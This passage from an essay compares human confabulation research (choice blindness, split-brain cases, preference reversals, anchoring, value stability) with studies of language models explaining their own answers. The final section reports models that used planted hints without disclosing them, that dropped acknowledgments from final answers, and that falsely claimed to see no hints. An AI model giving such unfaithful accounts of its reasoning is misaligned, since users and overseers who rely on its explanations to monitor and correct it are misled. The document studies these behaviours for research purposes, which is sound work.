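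Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped the chosen picture on 8 of 30 trials. Participants looked at the picture presented as their choice for five seconds before explaining why they chose it. During the task, the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pairs.

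Participants pointed out 56 percent of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified 84 percent. They also identified 83 percent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that the researchers hadn't swapped. Ten people never said anything during the experiment. Nine of them later explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. These eight gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, but because they knew they were doing so, they were not confabulating by the definition above.

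The results for faces were less clear. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, as in the original study. They reported 60 percent of the swaps when they happened, but later identified only 29 percent of those they had not reported. They may have missed most of these unreported swaps, but their memory for faces was also poor, since they later failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported.

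We can make a rough correction. People later identified 53 percent of the swaps they had certainly noticed, and wrongly picked about 9 percent of the pairs that hadn't been swapped. If *d* is the share of unreported swaps that people silently noticed, and they remembered those as well as the ones they had spoken about, then

0.53*d* + 0.09(1 − *d*) = 0.29

which gives a *d* of about 0.45. On that assumption, people had noticed a little under half of the swaps they let pass, and missed the rest.

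In both experiments, people's pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing about the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed, but pupils might respond to a mismatch that never reaches awareness, and an earlier team that found the same widening attributed it to mental effort. Grassi and colleagues also couldn't tell from the size of the response whether a person would speak up. They accept that their findings may not fully carry over to the card trick, in which people saw fewer swaps and couldn't blame them on a computer.

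### Doubting one's own memory

There is another possibility besides missing the swap and hiding it. A participant may feel that something is off and conclude that she has misremembered. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of misremembering which face she chose, and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the experimenter will hand her the wrong one. If the face in her hand conflicts with her memory, the probability that he made the mistake is

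(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

She should therefore blame herself. If she thought the experimenter was as likely to make a mistake as she was, the probability that the mistake was hers would be 50 percent, and she might well say something.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether such cues affect how often people notice that their choice has been swapped. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and could click a button marked "I chose the other card". After the first swap, some saw a fake error message and went for help. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed the problem either confidently or with obvious incompetence. A control group saw no error. In the second experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as a fellow participant and praised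 or criticized the laboratory before the task began. The table gives the share of participants who reported each swap.

| Experiment and group | First swap | Second swap | Third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake error, competent helper | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Fake error, incompetent helper | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |
| Waiting room, laboratory praised | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| Waiting room, laboratory run down | 25% | 20% | 15% |

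In both experiments, people reported more swaps just after they had reason to doubt the researchers, but the difference faded. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only a welcome message, which made the team sound either experienced or inexperienced. Again, the two groups differed only on the first swap.

In the last two experiments, people who doubted the researchers were also slightly more likely to report swaps that hadn't happened. So they had probably become more willing to act on a vague sense of error, and may not have become better at detecting swaps. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people report a mismatch only when an internal error signal passes a threshold, and that trust in the experimenter raises that threshold. But fewer than half of the people who had met the incompetent helper reported a swap, so trust explains only part of the effect.

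If politeness were the main cause of choice blindness, people who feel less social pressure should show less of it. Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, compared 16 autistic adults with 21 non-autistic adults, on the premise that autistic people are less susceptible to such pressure. The two groups missed swaps at equivalent rates, and the researchers concluded that social demands do not influence the effect. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The autistic participants' choices were also less stable when they saw the same pairs again, which could have made swaps harder for them to notice. And someone who notices a mismatch may keep quiet because she thinks she pressed the wrong key, rather than out of politeness.

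These experiments suggest that the original figures overstate how often people fail to notice that their choice has been switched. Some participants noticed and played along, and others probably distrusted their own memory. But at least some of the people who praised the wrong face seem to have been sincere, because the surprise at the debriefing and the errors in the memory test are hard to explain if everyone had noticed.

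### When the half of the brain that talks was not told

Politeness matters less in studies of split-brain patients, because the experimenters know which part of the brain received the information. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

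In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a young patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that controls speech had not seen the snow. When they asked him to explain, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

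In a similar test, an experimenter flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a drink. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which uses the information it has to explain whatever the person does.

These cases separate the cause from the explanation more clearly than the card trick does, but researchers have studied only about a dozen such patients intensively. Gazzaniga himself argued in 1983 that few of them had much language in the right hemisphere. A patient whose right hemisphere could not understand an instruction could not show this effect. All of them had lived with severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains were organized. The division between the hemispheres may also be incomplete. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who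 could say, or show with either hand, what had appeared on either side. The famous examples are single exchanges, so we can't tell from them how often a patient would have said "I don't know".

A larger difficulty is applying the result to everyone else. Surgery had cut the main route by which P.S.'s left hemisphere could have learned about the snow, so the case shows what a person may say when that route is missing. Healthy people still have it, and the case does not establish whether they use it when they explain themselves.

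### When people run out of reasons

People cannot always make up a reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, described people who were stuck for one in a study of 30 students, which they circulated in 2000 but never formally published. An interviewer told the students a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards.

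Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception and the absence of any emotional damage. Many gave up their reasons one by one but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*. They thought a quick intuition had produced the judgment and the students had looked for reasons only afterwards.

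Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that the students did have reasons. Most people they asked about the story did not believe it would really end without harm. A listener who thinks incest usually ends badly need not accept an interviewer's stipulation that nobody gets hurt. Others thought the act was wrong because it broke a moral rule, whether or not it did damage. After the researchers excluded everyone who had either kind of reason, almost nobody who condemned the act remained.

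This is a good objection to the claim that the students had no reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons produced their judgments. A person may believe that incest is harmful and still condemn this case out of disgust. Cillian McHugh and colleagues found in 2020 that people who endorsed such reasons often didn't mention them unprompted or didn't apply them consistently to other cases. That makes it less likely that the reasons produced the judgments, though people also apply many sincere principles inconsistently.

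Dumbfounding also suggests that people don't invent reasons endlessly. The students dropped explanations that the interviewer had rebutted, and some admitted they had none left. P.S. might have done the same if someone had told him there was no chicken shed.

### From some reasons to most reasons

The 2005 article raises the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs to be argued for. If people explain a face they rejected just as they explain one they chose, they may be making up both explanations.

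Explanations for choices people never made can resemble explanations for their real choices even if most of the latter are accurate. The explanations in the 2005 experiment averaged fewer than 40 characters, which left little room for differences. A person who remembered exactly what had attracted her might use the same words as one who was making it up. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues claim only that introspections about some forms of decision may sometimes be confabulatory. They say they would have preferred to find clear differences between the two sets of reports, which could have helped them recognize a truthful one. Without such differences, they still had to test whether ordinary explanations contain confabulation too.

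The experimenters had also set up the tasks so that the true reason would not work as an answer. The man who liked earrings could not explain the face in his hand by saying what had drawn him to the other one, and P.S. could not mention snow that his left hemisphere had never seen. People in these situations can produce fluent reasons without access to the cause. To find out how often they do so when the cause is available, researchers have to measure what drove people's choices and compare it with what they say, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films. Their participants' explanations were much more accurate than they would have been if people simply invented their reasons.

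## Values that shift when people are asked

Morris and colleagues could score people's explanations because each person weighed homes or films in roughly the same way over a hundred choices. The second step in the argument about AI is that people's values are often less steady than this, which can mean several things.

### Four ways to give an unreliable answer

Suppose Omar says he cares more about free time than money, and a scientist can inspect every cell in his brain and predict what he would do in any situation. Could she tell us whether he is right?

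If Omar has a fixed value that he can't see, the scientist could find it and tell him what it is. He may always have taken the better-paid job, for example, and would do so again however anyone worded the question. In that case, Omar doesn't know his own value, but he could learn it from better evidence.

Omar's value might instead depend on context. He reliably prefers money among ambitious colleagues and time at home with his children. The scientist would find a rule that links his preference to his surroundings. Omar may not know the rule, and she could teach it to him, but even she couldn't say which he prefers overall.

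Or Omar may never have weighed money against time, and may construct a preference only when someone asks. Until then, he has no preference to be ignorant of. The scientist would find the memories, feelings and habits he would use to form an answer, but not the answer itself. She could still predict his response to a particular question, so a constructed preference is hard to distinguish from a context-dependent one. But a context-dependent preference changes because home and work give Omar different reasons, while a constructed one may depend on something irrelevant, such as a number he has just heard. His constructed answer can also shape his later ones.

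Finally, Omar's value may change over the years. If he prefers money at 25 and time at 45, the scientist would find a definite answer at either age. Omar could know perfectly what he values now and still be wrong about what he will value later.

The scientist would not find a label that reads "money" in Omar's brain in any of these cases. Johansson follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs and desires as tools for predicting people, not as entities in the brain. On that view, even a fixed value is a pattern in what Omar would do, and the scientist would have to infer it from many cases. She might also find parts of him that want different things. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that "what he wants" could then mean what each part wants or what he ends up doing.

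### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

| | Safe bet | Risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 99% chance of $4 | 33% chance of $16 |
| Lose | 1% chance of $1 | 67% chance of $2 |

The *expected value* of a bet is the average result of playing it many times. For these two it is almost the same:

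Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Risky bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student with a single ranking of the two bets should ask more for the one he picked.

The students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time, but put the higher price on the risky bet 88 percent of the time. After choosing a safe bet, they priced its risky partner higher in 83 percent of cases, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. After choosing a risky bet, they priced the safe one higher in only 6 percent of cases.

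Perhaps each student had one ranking and made careless mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that he truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose he slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Now sort the answers into four shares:

- *a*: chose the safe bet and priced it higher (.085)
- *b*: chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher (.425)
- *c*: chose the risky bet but priced the safe one higher (.031)
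- *d*: chose the risky bet and priced it higher (.459)

The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) has a maximum of 0.25, at *p* = 0.5, so no single ranking with random slips fits the data. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of their preferences at almost 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the preferences they later reversed were just as strong.

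Lichtenstein and Slovic think people evaluate bets differently in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. For the safe bet he starts at $4 and needs to adjust little. For the risky bet he starts at $16, and if he only halves it he will ask $8, about twice the expected value. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point, and people pay more attention to the bets' other features. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. Increasing the possible win on the risky bet relative to the win on the safe one raised the risky bet's price but did not affect choices, while the size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

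Real money reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a third experiment, 14 students chose from every pair and priced every bet three times, then played for cash. Six of them always priced the risky bet higher after choosing the safe one, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

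The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 and tried to talk them out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused. In one interview, which Lichtenstein and Slovic made available as a transcript, the student had chosen the safe bet three times but priced it at 400 points and the risky one at 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that he should be willing to buy the risky bet from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would lose 149 points, and she could then repeat the trades. He agreed that his pattern "ain't so good", but could not find an answer to change. He said that a lower price for the risky bet would not be his true price, and that he would still be happier playing the safe one.

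It seems more natural to say that his preference depended on the question than that he really preferred the safe bet and was bad at pricing, because he defended the price almost as firmly as the choice. He knew both answers, and our scientist could add only an explanation of how he reached them. Another participant had already given one, saying that his choices and prices came from "two different models".

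### Arbitrary prices, consistent answers

The students had reasons for both answers, since a large prize and a good chance of winning are both attractive. But a person's social security number gives her no reason to pay more for a keyboard.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered an average of $56. Psychologists call such a starting number an *anchor*.

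Yet the students ranked related items consistently. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a student begins with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If her number is 25, her preferences don't determine whether she should buy at $25. But if she says yes, she has to value the better wine at more than $25, and her later answers are consistent with the first.

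The students may not have known what the products were worth, so the researchers had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second screech to make sure everyone knew exactly what they were pricing. Some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, while others considered 50 cents. They then named the payment they would need to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups sensibly asked for more to hear longer sounds.

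In another experiment, participants considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn for three different sounds, or the same amounts in the opposite order. For the third sound, those who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. If people simply followed the latest anchor, the first group would have asked for more. Instead, their first answer still influenced what they asked for after two later anchors.

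Later researchers have not always found effects this large. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak anchoring for ordinary goods. But where the effect does occur, it looks like a good case of a constructed value. Before the first question, the scientist would find a range of prices and no fact about which of them was the true one, and afterwards she would find a definite price.

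So consistent answers don't show that the value existed before the questions were asked. Someone who saw only the later prices could fit a formula to them and conclude that he had measured a settled preference. The same caution applies to the accurate reports that Morris and colleagues collected. A person could accurately report how she weighed rent and distance over a hundred choices even if she had settled on those weights only during the first few.

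In a version of the experiment with longer sounds and higher payments, people with high social security numbers asked for an average of $5.76 to hear the sound, and people with low ones asked for $3.55. They then ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. People seem to have had a fairly definite idea of how unpleasant the sound was, but a much vaguer idea of how much money they should get for hearing it.

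### Defending the opposite opinion

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) extended the swapped-faces experiment to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Half rated their agreement with general moral principles and half with statements about issues then in the Swedish news, on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). One statement was that large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic should be forbidden as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

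The original statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page. When she turned back, her ratings were beside statements with the opposite meaning, such as that the government should be *permitted* to monitor email. The experimenter asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, including two that had been reversed.

People corrected 47 percent of the reversals, including the few they mentioned only afterwards, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. Those who noticed a problem at the time thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The reversals people missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they were not limited to answers near the midpoint. People missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original answer was at one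 end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals.

Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. They agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their original position at least once.

Hall and colleagues ask in what sense an attitude can be real if the person who holds it will defend the opposite moments later. If we say it can't be, then about half of the positions people took on prominent moral questions were not real attitudes. If we blame the survey, most other surveys have the same problem. A third description fits many of these people. Someone may care steadily about both privacy and safety without having settled how to weigh them when it comes to email. The survey makes her choose. If she chooses privacy and is later shown an answer favoring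 safety as her own, she has honest reasons for that as well.

She might also have had a settled view and trusted the paper over her memory. If so, she was wrong about what she had written, and her opinion should return once the paper is gone. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether it does. They ran the survey on a tablet with 140 people, and again with 232. The tablet reversed two of each person's answers on issues such as whether the state should take over running schools. Half the participants only confirmed the answers on the screen, and the rest also explained them. Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week later, before learning of the trick.

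| Share of answers on the opposite side from the original | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals accepted, minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| Reversals accepted, a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Reversals corrected, a week later | 10% | 8% |
| Answers left alone, a week later | 12% | 17% |

These figures overstate the trick's effect. People accepted only about half of the reversals, mostly on answers they had been less confident about, which might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the reversed answers, accepted or not, because the researchers chose at random which answers to reverse. A week later, about 26 percent of the reversed answers had switched sides in the first experiment and 27 percent in the second, compared with 12 and 17 percent of the answers left alone. The trick therefore changed between one in ten and one in seven of the reversed answers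 for at least a week.

Most people, then, kept their original opinion or returned to it. That suggests they had an opinion of some sort, even if they could briefly lose track of it. A minority came to hold the opinion they had mistakenly believed was theirs.

Among people who accepted a reversal, those who gave reasons for it moved about 10 points further towards it on a 100-point scale than those who merely confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues found no evidence that talking for longer made a difference. The people who gave reasons were confabulating, but giving their accounts made them partly true. Asking people to explain their values in order to measure them may therefore change those values.

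### What stays the same for decades

People's answers don't vary widely from year to year, as we would expect if opinions were always this easy to move. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. Only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated, and those changed gradually.

Researchers who study more general values often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. People differ in how they rank these values. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, an analysis of a 12-year Dutch survey, researchers consider the rankings relatively stable after childhood, though they may still change.

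The longest studies have found some change in adults' values. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed German peace activists for 18 years and a representative sample of Germans for 26. Values kept changing up to about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. On average, people came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about status and success. Smallenbroek and colleagues also report that in a Dutch survey, younger adults changed more than older ones, and the importance of pleasure, achievement and conformity did not change within individuals. The evidence is limited. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that follow the same adults over time, most of them for three years or less. Average trends can also hide individual changes in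 opposite directions.

Findings of slow change over decades don't contradict findings of large shifts within an hour, because the researchers asked about different things. A person can rank security above adventure all her life without having a fixed price for a keyboard or a settled opinion on email surveillance. Her general values limit her answers to such questions but don't determine them.

The long-term studies may also overstate stability, because researchers usually ask the same questions in the same form each time so that they can compare the answers. The student with the two bets would have looked perfectly stable if he had only been asked to choose, and nearly as stable if he had only been asked for prices. Researchers have to vary the question to find out whether a value depends on it, and those who have done this with language models have also found shifts.

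People may also know less about how their values will change than about what those values are now. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the part on values, some participants filled in a questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared the forecasts of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both cover the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected.

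One weakness of the comparison is that it sets one group's forecasts against another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Also, a forecast of no change isn't necessarily an illusion. Suppose Omar gives security a 4 today, and in ten years is equally likely to give it a 3 or a 5. If he forecasts a 4, he will be off by a point either way, and a researcher will record that he predicted no change, but no other forecast would have been closer on average. This objection works only when people can't tell which way they will change. The German results suggest that they sometimes could, since a young adult who knew the usual trends could predict some of her own changes.

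### Knowing one's mind by making it up

The philosopher Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) suggests that constructing a value when asked need not be a defect. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a war, you think about the state of the world rather than search your mind for a belief. You then know what you believe because you have just made up your mind. Moran thinks we ordinarily know many of our attitudes in this way, by deliberating.

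Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts her therapist's view that she resents her brother, although she can see nothing to resent. She may be right, but she knows about her resentment only from the evidence, as her therapist does. He calls this being estranged from one's own attitude.

On this account, the person in the park who had never weighed privacy against safety wasn't failing to introspect, because she could come to know her view by forming one. Nobody else could do that for her. This privileged access doesn't require looking inward, so evidence that people are bad at observing their own minds doesn't count against it. But it leaves open whether she gains knowledge of her *values*.

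Suppose Lena manages building projects and tells clients the work is on schedule when it isn't. One evening she thinks it over and decides that telling the truth matters more than avoiding an awkward call. "I value honesty," she says, and she means it. Over the next month she has twenty awkward calls and lies in fourteen of them.

When Lena spoke, she didn't need to consult any evidence about herself to know what she had concluded. But the scientist would have found that her judgement, though sincere, was weaker than her habit of avoiding trouble. If a value is a disposition that shows across many choices, Lena did not yet value honesty, and she could not have learned that by deliberating about whether honesty is worthwhile.

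It seems better to say that her commitment was too weak than that she never really made one. If going on lying meant that she had never committed herself, only her later conduct could show whether the commitment was real, and she would lose the special authority that Moran wants to give her. If her commitment was real but weak, she can still tell us with authority what she has resolved to do, though not whether she will do it.

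Moran recognizes that people don't always do what they have resolved to do. He takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can't rely on his resolution as if it were a fact about him, like his height, because it lasts only as long as he keeps to it. But if he merely predicts from his record that he will probably gamble again, he treats his own decision as something that will happen to him.

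Lena needs both points of view. It would be evasive of her to pick up the phone thinking there is a 70 percent chance she will lie, as though it were not up to her. But she should look at the fourteen calls when she considers whether to have a colleague send the progress reports instead, and so should an employer deciding whether to trust her.

Someone who asks an AI to confirm that it will stay honest is in the employer's position. They need to know what the AI will do as well as what it has concluded. If they are asking about a successor, even the AI's strongest commitment would not settle the question, because the AI cannot decide for another system.

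## When a language model explains its own answer

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a single answer more directly than they can check a shopper's explanation of her choice. They can ask the model the same question again with one detail changed, and it starts with the same weights and no memory of the first conversation. Nisbett and Wilson could not retest a shopper with the stockings in a new order without her remembering the first test.

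A *faithful explanation* names the factors that produced the answer. An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a factor that mattered or cites one that didn't. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A pupil who copies the right answer from a neighbour and then writes a valid proof has given a correct argument but an unfaithful explanation of how they got the answer.

An explanation that a model gives after it has answered can't have helped produce the answer. The stocking shoppers and the people holding the wrong photograph also explained their choices afterward, so this is the kind of model explanation that most resembles their reports. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can influence the answer. The nearest human counterpart is thinking aloud, though a chain of thought can also hold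 intermediate results, like the digits someone jots down during a long sum. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, usually in a separate passage before the final answer.

A model may write out its reasoning before its answer without using that reasoning to reach the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by altering chains of thought, for example by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answers changed. Suppose a model has written that a train leaves at three and takes two hours. If the researchers change two hours to four and the model still answers "five o'clock", it didn't rely on that step. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps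 because they could more often reach the answer without the written steps.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in the prompts they gave to language models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), some of these biases were patterns in the position of the answers, while others attributed an answer to an authority. The biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The result resembles that of the stocking experiment, except that the models wrote their reasons before answering.

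Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the method to reasoning models in a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They asked a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and an answer key that the model was not supposed to have. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

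Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and his own wording of the hints. The table shows how often a chain of thought disclosed a hint that had changed the answer, under two scoring methods.

| Hint | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
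| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone found this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79% | 88% |

For the strict score, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The loose method accepted any chain of thought that contained telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models. With the professor hint, nearly all the chains of thought passed the loose test, but only about half passed the strict one. A model might pass only the loose test if it wrote that the professor favours C and that it would work the problem out for itself, then arrived at C. Similarly, the students who said "Tide" remembered the word pair but cited the box to explain their answer.

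The sixth hint most resembled the stocking experiment. Young reordered the options so that the target answer always came first. This changed only 186 answers, and he left the hint out of the comparison, partly because it added no text for a chain of thought to mention.

Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 70 percent of cases by the strict score and 83 percent by the loose one. The strict scores for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent and were largely unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. These percentages are useful for comparing models within one study, but not for estimating how often models disclose their reasons in general.

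In some of the runs counted as failures, the model may have been right not to mention the hint. Adding almost any sentence to a hard question can change a model's answer, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the hinted one. The hint about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only 650 of about 6,000 runs. If chance alone would have moved the models to the hinted option in 2 percent of runs, it accounts for about 120 of those 650. Excluding those 120 would still leave the disclosure rate for this hint below 45 percent, the lowest of the five.

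Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answers separately. References to the hint appeared in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Training may instead favour final answers that argue for the chosen option, whatever led to it. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer gets a less faithful explanation. The model had already written down the missing information, so self-opacity isn't the cause. In this respect the model is more like the people who noticed that their picture had changed and praised it anyway than like P.S., whose left hemisphere never saw the snow.

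*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models went further than leaving out the hints they were using, and wrote "I don't see any hints in this question." That statement was false about the question and also misrepresented how the models reached their answers.

### Can an explanation leave out the hint and still be faithful?

A hint can change a model's answer even when it adds little support for the new one. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 41 percent and option C 40 percent, and always picks the likelier one. A hint that adds two percentage points to C will change the answer, although nearly all the support for C came from the question itself. If the model explains C by discussing only the question, it leaves out a small influence on its answer, but that influence is why it chose C instead of B, and someone checking for bias needs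 to know about it.

To identify such a factor, the model has to work out what it would have answered without the hint. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models cannot do this faithfully once they have seen biasing information about a user. They could when researchers let them send the question, without that information, to a fresh copy of themselves. The researchers who plant hints use much the same method, which requires no introspection.

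A second objection is that omission isn't fabrication. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short explanation of a computation with billions of steps has to leave out almost everything, as human explanations do. If a model gives three considerations that affected its answer and omits a fourth, its account is incomplete but not confabulated. It would be confabulated if the three considerations had played no part. The hint studies usually can't distinguish these cases, because they show what changed the answer but not how the model arrived at it.

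The tests may also be unfair to chains of thought, because a model can use a hint without written steps, since it only has to copy a letter. On a problem too long to solve without written steps, the model has to write down intermediate results, and false ones would tend to make the answer wrong. Lanham and colleagues found that the benefit of a chain of thought didn't seem to come from its exact phrasing or from the extra computation alone, which suggests that the content of the steps often matters. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the related argument that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't mirror the internal computation.

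This is a good reason to trust necessary steps more than optional ones. But even a necessary chain of thought may show a model's calculations and omit what led it to favour one approach over another. Similarly, an accountant's working can show exactly how she calculated a tax bill without showing why she chose the most generous reading of the rules.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

To tell whether a model has made up its explanation, researchers need to know how it produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, added two numbers.

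A single unit in a language model usually has many unrelated roles, which makes its activations hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that approximately reproduced the model's activations using *features*, which are units that more often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They could then trace which features strengthened or weakened others in producing a given answer.

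For 36 + 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other dealt with the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Neither was enough alone. The estimate could not separate 92 from 95, and the last digit was equally compatible with 15, 85 and 95. Together they pointed to 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5:

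|95 − 92| = 3, but |85 − 92| = 7

The researchers had told the model to answer in one word, so it could not write out any steps. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this longer exchange and found the same features. The explanation was right that 6 and 9 had been combined, but the trace showed no carrying; the rough estimate had determined the tens digit instead.

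The researchers also confirmed that the last-digit feature works as labeled. It was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

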